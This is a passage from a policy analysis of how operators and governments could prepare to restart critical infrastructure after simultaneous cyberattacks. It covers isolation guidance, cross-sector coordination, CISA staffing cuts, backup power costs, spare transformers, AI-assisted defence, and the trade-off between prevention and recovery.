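The guide lists reduced outside visibility as a risk of isolation, along with missed security updates and infected portable drives. Reduced visibility could be a serious problem after a simultaneous attack, because an isolated utility may not learn that others have found the same intruder, or that the gas supplier it depends on is about to stop deliveries.

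### Where planning operator by operator falls short

CI Fortify is voluntary, and WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* presents the July guide as a planning resource for water utilities. Crowell & Moring expects the American guidance to matter anyway, because regulators, insurers and courts may ask after an incident whether a company had followed it. That seems plausible, although the firm sells advice on the subject.

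The bigger limitation for a simultaneous attack is that each operator makes and tests its plan separately. Suppose a power company and a phone company each show that they can run in isolation for 90 days. The power company's staff could still make calls during its test, and the grid was still supplying the phone company's exchanges during the other. If both companies are attacked at once and the exchanges have five days of fuel, the power company's 90-day result is a poor guide to what happens after day five.

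Isolation can also make things harder for companies that have not been attacked, even when it is a sensible decision for the isolated company's own systems. If ten companies all exchange data with each other, they have 45 connections. When three isolate themselves completely, 24 of those connections disappear.

The July guide addresses part of this problem. It warns that isolation can disrupt connections to other utilities and to the organisations that dispatch power, and it tells operators to work through these dependencies with the companies affected. But it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking that the resulting plans are compatible. Operators could do much to make their plans compatible by telling each other when they expect to isolate, which data they will stop sending and how they will report essential readings by voice.

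CI Fortify's delivery targets would also be a good starting point for a joint plan, because planners could compare the power a phone company needs with what the power company has reserved for it. Somebody would have to collect both figures, though, and the companies may be reluctant to share them.

### Objections over cost and unknown dependencies

CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026) reported several criticisms of the American version when it came out. Richard Forno of the UMBC Cybersecurity Institute argued that operators would need "a ton of resources on hot standby" and that many companies would not pay for them. He also thought the advice looked like traditional continuity planning and incident response, which organisations should have adopted long ago.

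CISA's approach is less demanding than a complete standby system. Officials told reporters they wanted controlled isolation, with local and manual operation when necessary, rather than the traditional practice of permanent disconnection. An operator also needs to supply only its critical customers, at an agreed level. The Australian guidance adds that the same preparations help in storms and accidents, and the July guide describes separation as a series of gradual improvements. These points only partly answer the objection about cost, because a company that pays for isolation shares the benefit with its customers and neighbours.

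Forno's point that the advice is familiar seems less damaging. Repeating the advice may be worthwhile if companies have neglected continuity planning for years, and assuming that attackers are already inside their systems is a real change from planning for storms. But Forno's point does suggest that another voluntary document may not be enough.

The objection about unknown dependencies is stronger. James Winebrenner, who runs the network security company Elisity, said that operators can't plan to work for weeks without third parties until they can list those third parties, and that "most operators can't". He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it fits outages such as the one at Rogers in Canada, where the company had not prepared for losing the network its own engineers used.

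CISA aims to address this by helping operators map their dependencies through assessments, which were already being piloted in May. It also wants operators to test their plans, which can reveal dependencies that nobody had listed. Whether this works depends on how many operators CISA can reach and whether the tests include the companies at the other end of each connection.

### The five assumptions compared

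The table compares the main documents. Its grid plans are not designed around an active intruder, although operators may have separate procedures for that.

| Plan | Sectors down | Outside help | Communications | Attacker still present | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US grid restoration plans | The grid | Often power from a neighbouring grid | Needed, at least by voice | Not a main assumption | No set limit |
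| FEMA's power outage annex | Power, then others | Federal agencies assist | In a separate annex | Mostly left to the cyber plan | Long-term |
| US cyber incident plan, 2016 | Any that are attacked | Federal specialists assist | Agencies need them to coordinate | Yes | No set limit |
| NIAC report, 2018 | Power, then several others | Mutual aid runs out | A new backup system is needed | Possible | Up to six months |
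| British restoration standard | The grid | Mainly contracted power stations | Tested as part of preparations | Not a main assumption | Five days |
| EU restoration code | The grid | Neighbouring countries, if able | Voice links with 24 hours of backup power | Not a main assumption | No set limit |
| CI Fortify, Australia | The operator's own systems | Cut off during isolation | Cut off during isolation | Yes | Three months |
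| CI Fortify, United States | The operator's own systems and its suppliers | Unreliable | Unreliable | Yes | Weeks to months |
| Joint guide, July 2026 | The operator's own systems | Scarce, because operators compete for it | Carriers may be hostile | Yes | An extended period |

The grid plans give the most detail on restarting equipment but make the mildest assumptions. NIAC's 2018 report assumes the widest failure, and CI Fortify assumes the most realistic attacker. A government could probably combine them with little new work by asking grid operators whether their existing restart plans would still work if several sectors failed, as in the NIAC report, and communications were unreliable, as in CI Fortify. That would expose gaps more quickly than writing another general framework.

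### Who can decide between sectors?

A joint plan also needs someone who can settle conflicts. In the United States, the companies that run the grid make operational decisions, and regional coordinators oversee them. A law passed in December 2015 lets the energy secretary issue orders to protect or restore critical electricity facilities during an emergency declared by the president. The government can use this power to have electricity restored to a military base before a shopping district, but the law doesn't let the secretary tell a phone company which exchange to repair first.

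When the law passed, Paul Stockton, a former Pentagon official, told Behr that the remaining challenge was to decide how the secretary would use the new authority. Participants in a 2018 exercise practised such an order, but in 2026 it was apparently still unclear how much electricity critical defence sites need.

FEMA coordinates the federal response and recovery across agencies, according to a Department of Energy summary of federal roles (2022). Other agencies share information and can waive some rules to speed up restoration. But coordinating does not mean FEMA can give orders. If the power company wants the last available fuel for a substation and the phone company wants it for an exchange, FEMA can bring them together and offer more fuel, but private companies own most of the equipment and states do much of the regulating. Texas, for example, set the gas rationing rules that put homes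 ahead of black-start stations.

The president is probably the only official with authority over all the sectors. Presidents can declare a national emergency and have special powers over several industries, but they can't settle hundreds of disputes a day over fuel and engineers. They would need to delegate that work, and it would help if companies knew beforehand who would do it and what principles that person would apply.

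Britain's law is simpler on paper. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary emergency regulations that cover any sector, subject to limits and approval by Parliament. The EU leaves such decisions largely to its members. Austria's nine provinces are mainly responsible for disaster management, though a federal law in force since 2024 created a national body to coordinate crisis response. To use broad powers well, officials would still need a schedule showing which repairs must come first because others depend on them.

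### CISA's priorities and its shrinking staff

CISA is the American agency best placed to compare plans across sectors, and it moved towards doing so in October 2026 when it published a strategy called CISA 2030, with the pillars "defend, harden, prevail" (Starks (2026), *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*). Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out*, describes its aims as stronger cyber defence, protected infrastructure and national resilience. The strategy also set a yearlong schedule for reviewing the agency's capabilities (DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

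An internal memo from Andersen on 2 November was more specific, making it a focus for the 2027 fiscal year to understand risky interdependencies between infrastructures (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that guidance to staff set out what senior officials need to know about national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond. A joint restart plan would need this information, but CISA would have to collect it and share it with operators.

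The agency has far fewer people to do this work than it had two years ago. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left by August 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). In November 2025, the acting director told staff that about 40 percent of positions in key mission areas were vacant, according to a memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive. The government has since approved 329 new hires, which would replace about a third of the people who left. The regional offices that are supposed to help with CI Fortify assessments are among the hardest hit, and Andersen said they were a high priority for hiring.

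Geller (2026) reported on 1 September, in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, that those offices would stop offering six kinds of free review. One examined how well organisations manage their dependence on outside suppliers, and another covered how they handle incidents. According to a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, CISA said it wanted to reduce redundancy and now directs operators to its general cybersecurity goals instead. Geller attributes the decision to concerns about workload, while Alger (2026), in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, connects it with budget cuts.

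The CI Fortify assessments may be better suited to a simultaneous attack than the six reviews that came before them, since they directly examine whether an operator can run in isolation. But ending a review of outside dependencies makes the strongest objection to CI Fortify harder to answer, because a small water utility that doesn't know which suppliers it relies on may not find out from a list of goals.

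The president's budget proposal for 2027 would cut another $700 million from CISA's budget, which could mean 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*). If Congress agreed, the agency would have roughly half of its original workforce, even after the planned hiring. Its leadership was also unsettled in November, when the Senate was due to hold a hearing for Michael LoSapio, the president's nominee for director (McKay (2026), in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*).

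CISA expects isolation and recovery planning to reduce the threat "within the next few years", but Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2025 that experts were predicting a crisis with China in 2027. If a crisis came that soon, most operators would have to rely on the plans they have now.

### Plans the public cannot see

Governments also have classified plans for war and for keeping themselves running, and utilities keep the details of their restoration plans confidential. Some of these plans may include a schedule for restarting services across sectors, so the lack of a published schedule is only weak evidence that none exists. Outsiders can't judge how good the plans are.

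Keeping a detailed restart plan secret makes sense, because the plan would also show an attacker what to disrupt. Even FEMA's outage annex is marked for restricted distribution, although copies are online. But a joint restart would involve gas companies, fuel suppliers, phone companies and many small utilities, and their staff would have to act within hours, perhaps without working phones. They could use a secret schedule only if each company already had its own part on paper and had practised it.

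## Which preparations would shorten recovery, and what do they cost?

For a cyberattack, the best-value preparations are probably practising manual operation, keeping voice links working, and adding backup power at the sites needed for a restart. Spare transformers save far more time if an attack destroys the originals, but delivery takes years, and many cyberattacks would leave the originals intact.

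A preparation shortens recovery only if it removes a delay that is holding up other work. For example, a bigger battery at a telephone exchange could save days if the exchange would otherwise fail an hour before the power restart is complete, but it makes no difference if the existing battery already lasts long enough.

| Preparation | Delay it could remove | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer endurance at communications sites and substations | A restart that stalls when batteries run out | Strong, from several blackouts | £2.2–4.4 billion for four hours at British mobile masts; much less for selected sites |
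| Voice and data links that utilities own | Hours per island, or a complete standstill | Strong for voice, from outages and exercises | Depends on terrain and number of sites |
| Black-start units with fuel on site | Days, if gas deliveries stop | Strong, mainly from cold weather | About $1 million of oil for 50 MW over three days, plus tanks and upkeep |
| Local islands and microgrids | Most of the wait, for the sites they serve | Trials on small grids | Varies widely; one large battery cost $38 million in 2016 |
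| Spare large transformers | Two years or more, if the originals are destroyed | Strong on delivery times | No standard price; up 77 percent since 2019 |
| Spare controllers | Days or weeks | Moderate, from attacks in Ukraine | Equipment, plus work to keep settings current |
| Staff who can work by hand | The wait for remote control to return | Strong for small outages, weaker for national ones | Mostly wages |

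### Backup power for phones and substations

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has estimated the cost of keeping mobile masts running longer without grid power. According to its *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025), about 20 percent of masts can already run for at least an hour without it, and 5 percent for at least six hours. About two thirds of people could still make emergency calls during an outage of up to an hour, partly because phones can use any network for emergency calls.

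The next table gives the estimated cost of extending backup to the rest of the masts on all four networks, in 2024 prices.

| Backup at each mast | Cost |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | £250–500 million |
| 1 hour | £1.1–2.2 billion |
| 2 hours | £1.7–3.4 billion |
| 4 hours | £2.2–4.4 billion |

Four hours of backup cost only twice as much as one, presumably because much of the expense comes from altering the site, however long the backup lasts. Protecting only emergency calls saves more. Ofcom estimates that nearly everyone could keep access to them for four hours for about £1 billion, since not every network would need backup in every place. The mobile operator VMO2, which has a commercial interest in a smaller bill, also argued for targeted measures instead of an hour of backup at every mast, and Ofcom's figures support its argument.

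Four hours of backup power at mobile masts is a sensible target for ordinary power cuts, about 90 percent of which last between three minutes and three hours. It is much too short for a national restart, since Britain's target is to restore 60 percent of electricity demand within 24 hours. Generators at selected masts might then be more useful than batteries at every mast. Ofcom puts a generator with three days of backup at roughly £55,000 per site, so 2,000 sites would cost £110 million. The estimate uses prices about ten years old, adjusted for inflation. Some sites lack the space or structural strength for a generator, and busy masts would run for only one or two days.

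Spain has chosen a similar target after its 2025 blackout. *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026) describes a plan that would require operators to maintain mobile coverage for four hours for 75 percent of the population, phased in over three years. Facilities whose failure could affect several regions would need 12 hours of backup, and national control centres would need 24. In the 2025 blackout, four-hour batteries would have run out at about 16:30, at least six hours before supply reached half of demand. The control centres would have kept running, so the networks could have recovered quickly as power returned to the masts, but repair crews in many places would have had no mobile service that evening.

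The ministry's impact assessment, *Memoria del análisis de impacto normativo del proyecto de Real Decreto* (2025), estimated that an earlier draft would cost operators €51–73 million. In that draft, the ministry (2025) required coverage for 85 percent of the population but let operators favour voice over data. The estimate is less than €1.50 per resident, whereas Ofcom's £1 billion is about £15. The two plans differ in coverage and in the services they protect, but a gap this large is a reason not to rely on either figure to estimate costs in a third country.

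Most Spanish operators had opposed general backup requirements, citing technical, financial and logistical limits. Others supported more backup at critical centres if public money helped fund it. The government lowered its target for mobile coverage during blackouts to 75 percent after consulting operators and the competition regulator, according to Telecompaper's *Spain to require anti-blackout batteries guaranteeing 75% mobile coverage*. In late October, the decree had EU clearance and was awaiting cabinet approval. It would let operators share the cost with the companies that own the towers (El Español's *El nuevo decreto anti-apagones permitirá que las 'telecos' compartan con las torreras* (2026)).

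California requires 72 hours of backup power in areas at high risk of fire, and Japan requires at least 24 hours near government offices. Switzerland has considered requiring 72 hours nationwide, at an estimated 145 million francs a year, or about 16 francs per resident. Ofcom did not assess whether any of these levels is worth its cost. That depends on how likely a long blackout is, which nobody can estimate well.

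The case for longer-lasting backup power is simpler at substations because there are fewer sites and the utility chooses which ones matter. In 2017, FERC staff recommended that utilities extend backup power beyond normal battery life along their restoration paths. Generators add no endurance if their stored diesel has gone stale, so some of the utilities the staff studied used fuel with a long shelf life or checked its quality regularly.

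### Links, people and access

If money is short, voice links should come before data links, because a restart can go ahead without remote control but may stop if nobody can reach the crews. A data link that restored remote control would save time on each step, for a total of more than three hours in the earlier example of an island with 20 blocks of customers.

The National Academies describe utilities that fit repair trucks with generators and communications equipment so that crews can keep working while the grid and public networks are down. Equipping trucks costs less than building a permanent link to every site, but trucks on opposite sides of a mountain still need a way to communicate.

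Practice at manual operation is also cheap. If 150 field staff each spend two extra days a year on it, at an assumed $600 a day, it costs $180,000 a year. Finding enough people to operate equipment manually while also rebuilding the control systems is harder. Retired operators and staff from other departments could help, but only if they train as well.

Repair crews also need access to damaged sites. The National Academies found that crews may be held up because they have no standing arrangement with the police, and that officers at roadblocks do not always know about informal agreements between senior officials. After an attack, investigators might also treat a substation as a crime scene or its computers as evidence. The National Academies recommended official credentials for selected utility staff, along with agreements on liability. These measures would mostly take negotiation, and they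 could remove a delay that stockpiling batteries or spare parts would not.

Preparing well in advance matters more for cyberattacks than for storms, because a cyberattack may come without days of warning. In the week before Hurricane Katrina, Southern Company, an American utility group, and its subsidiaries spent more than $7 million moving people and supplies into position.

### Fuel and local islands

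Backup oil for a black-start unit is fairly cheap. A 50 MW gas turbine running on oil for 72 hours produces 3,600 megawatt-hours. If it gets 3.6 kilowatt-hours of electricity from each litre, it burns about a million litres, which would cost $1 million at a dollar a litre. Tanks, fuel treatment and equipment for burning oil cost extra. A unit that took days to get gas again could delay recovery across a whole region, so the backup is probably worth paying for wherever the nearest alternative also depends on a pipeline.

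Batteries may eventually do more of this work, but they and other equipment connected through inverters are "far from ready to lead blackstart restoration", according to the publisher's summary of Stockton and Beck's *Electric Infrastructure Protection (E-PRO®) Handbook V*. The publisher, a group that campaigns for protection against very large blackouts, expects gas-fired generators to remain vital for many years. Utilities deciding where to add units can use a planning tool, developed by the research institute EPRI, that compares possible locations and sizes.

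A microgrid is a small power network, such as one serving a campus or a group of public buildings, that can separate from the main grid and run on its own generators and batteries. The sites it serves don't have to wait for the main grid to restart, which frees the main black-start units for other work. According to the National Academies, operators may also be able to join several microgrids into a larger island and restore the grid outwards from there.

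The first benefit is much better established than the second. To use microgrids in a restart, grid operators must be able to monitor and control them, including the many they don't own. The National Academies therefore recommended working out contracts and technical requirements in advance. Without these contracts and requirements, each microgrid adds a power source that could connect at the wrong moment.

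Running a microgrid for days on batteries alone is expensive. A town that needs 5 MW for essential services would use 360 megawatt-hours in 72 hours, 18 times what the Californian battery described earlier can store. Batteries have become much cheaper since 2016, but a microgrid that has to last that long will normally also need solar panels, a generator or both.

### Spare parts

Large transformers are the clearest example of a part that cannot be bought in an emergency. *Mind the gap*, by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, gives average delivery times in the second quarter of 2025 of 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. At that rate, a power transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive in spring 2029. By May 2026, waits for high-capacity units were as long as four years, according to PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026).

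Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, disputes that there is a shortage. He said in POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* that a standard substation transformer could arrive 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings, and that utilities' purchasing rules kept them from using alternative suppliers. Tarver would profit if utilities changed those rules. But even 12 months is far too long to wait after an attack, so whether he is right affects the cost of building a reserve more than the need for one.

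Sometimes parts or other equipment are more useful to stock than a whole transformer. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports two-year waits for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry a conductor through a transformer's casing. A stored transformer therefore saves a utility very little time if it has no bushings to fit it. The wait for switchgear averaged 44 weeks in the Wood Mackenzie survey.

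Most large transformers are custom-built, which makes sharing difficult. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University recommend more standard designs, so that one unit can replace another. Suppose ten utilities use the same design, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of needing a spare. If the failures are independent, two shared spares will be enough in about 99 years out of 100. But a reserve sized for ordinary failures is too small for a simultaneous attack. If five of the utilities each lose a transformer in one attack, three of them will have to wait for a replacement.

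Building a reserve now would also compete with new grid connections for transformers. The Johns Hopkins study projects that, if demand stays high, the United States will be almost 15 percent short of transformers over the next four years, or about 25 percent short if trade is disrupted. Yury Dvorkin, who led the study, expects deliveries to go first "to whoever can pay the highest premium", and a small utility would struggle to outbid a data centre company. If demand grows only modestly, there would be enough transformers, so the best time to buy may come later, although the risk of an attack exists now.

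Spare controllers deserve priority in preparing for cyberattacks because attackers can ruin the installed ones without damaging the heavy equipment. Suppose an attack disables 60 controllers and the vendor can deliver ten a week. The last replacement arrives after six weeks, or after three if the utility already has 30 spares that match its installed equipment.

### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders' best-demonstrated use of AI is finding flaws before an attack. In August 2025, DARPA finished a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. The British government's trial on its own networks, mentioned earlier, found hundreds of potential problems.

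A utility could also let an AI model attack a copy of its network. The British tests of 2026 suggest that the computing might cost a few hundred dollars per attempt. Building a realistic copy could take months and would cost far more.

Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, particularly in operational technology (OT). Suppose AI finds 300 flaws in a plant's control systems, and engineers can safely fix five in each of four planned outages a year. Fixing them all would take 15 years, which is the working life of much of this equipment. AI can help engineers choose which flaws to fix first or draft the repairs, but someone still has to test the changes on equipment that must not fail.

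During a rebuild, AI could check whether settings are safe. Ordinary software can already check whether a file matches an approved copy, so AI would be more useful where that copy is missing or out of date and someone has to judge whether a setting was changed by sabotage or by earlier maintenance.

False alarms limit how much time the tool saves. If a utility has 10,000 settings files and the tool wrongly flags 1 percent, crews must investigate 100 files. If each file is at a different site, 15 pairs of staff each visiting two sites a day would need more than three days, about half the time needed to visit all 200 sites in the earlier example. Crews would save the other half only if they trusted the 9,900 files the tool had passed.

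AI could also propose switching plans, the sequences in which operators close breakers and connect customers. The planning and power-flow software from Sandia and Carnegie Mellon described earlier relies mainly on mathematical optimisation and simulation. An AI model might draft plans faster, and a simulator could then reject any that would overload a line or let the frequency fall too far. This looks promising because the simulator can check the physics without relying on the model's judgment, as long as the grid readings it uses are correct. However, a model's success at finding software flaws is weak evidence that it can restart a grid.

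If these tools run in a distant data centre, a utility could lose access to them during a blackout or when its network is isolated. It could keep a smaller model on its own server instead. If the server and its cooling draw 10 kilowatts, running them for 72 hours takes 720 kilowatt-hours, or about 200 litres of diesel at the efficiency assumed above. Fuel is a minor problem, but the utility would also have to keep the server free of malware, and the model would probably be less capable than the leading ones.

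The safest approach is to use AI heavily in preparing for an attack, so that recovery depends on it as little as possible. Engineers could use a leading model to find circular dependencies and draft restart plans for many situations, check the plans with a simulator, and print the ones that work.

### Prevention or recovery?

The case for prevention is that it can avert harm that even a fast recovery cannot undo, such as deaths in the first hours of a blackout, and it avoids the need to rebuild. Fixing a flaw in one widely used program also protects every operator that runs it, and AI has made such flaws cheaper to find. Most spending on prevention also helps against ordinary crime, whereas a restart plan may go unused for decades.

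Supporters of recovery answer that some attacks will succeed anyway. The next table extends the earlier example of an attacker who tries to disrupt at least one utility in each of four sectors, and again assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance that one attempt works | Attempts per sector | Chance of disrupting all four sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 89% |
| 15% | 10 | 42% |
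| 5% | 10 | 3% |
| 5% | 60 | 83% |

Good prevention has a large effect in the third row, but the attacker can undo most of it by trying six times as often, which AI makes easier. Recovery measures also help after storms, accidents and faulty updates, which network security would not prevent.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether defenders can detect and stop repeated attempts. The third row is the better guide if they can, and the fourth is better if attempts remain easy to make and hard to notice. The case for prevention is strong for office systems that staff can update every week, but the case for recovery is stronger for old controllers that go unrepaired for months.

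Expected harm is roughly the chance of an outage multiplied by its length, so halving either one halves the total. Companies already have good reason to pay for prevention, because break-ins cost them money directly. They have less reason to pay for a faster joint restart, since much of the benefit goes to their neighbours, so public money would probably do more if spent on recovery. Advice to industry is also shifting toward recovery. In November 2026, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a trade group of operators, urged chief executives to prioritise assets and test response and recovery (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*).

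### Local self-sufficiency or stronger links?

Past blackouts suggest favouring links between regions, because neighbouring grids that still had power helped restart the grids of Spain and South Australia when some local black starts failed. Links also earn money in normal years by carrying traded electricity, while much local backup equipment stands idle.

Advocates of local self-sufficiency can point out that those neighbours were not under attack. Suppose a region has two neighbours, and each has a 90 percent chance of being able to help after an ordinary blackout. If their failures are independent, at least one can help 99 percent of the time. If a simultaneous attack lowers each chance to 40 percent, the chance that at least one can help falls to 64 percent if their failures are still independent, and to 40 percent if they always fail together. A hospital with its own power supply does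 not depend on either neighbour. New long-distance links also need large transformers and switchgear, so they would take years to build.

A country's first link to a neighboring grid probably helps much more than its third, as Spain's recovery suggested. A well-connected country preparing for a simultaneous attack should therefore probably spend any additional money locally, starting with the communications hubs, fuel depots and pumping stations needed for the restart. In Texas, which has only small links to other grids, another link might still shorten recovery more than local spending would, provided the state could also restart without it.
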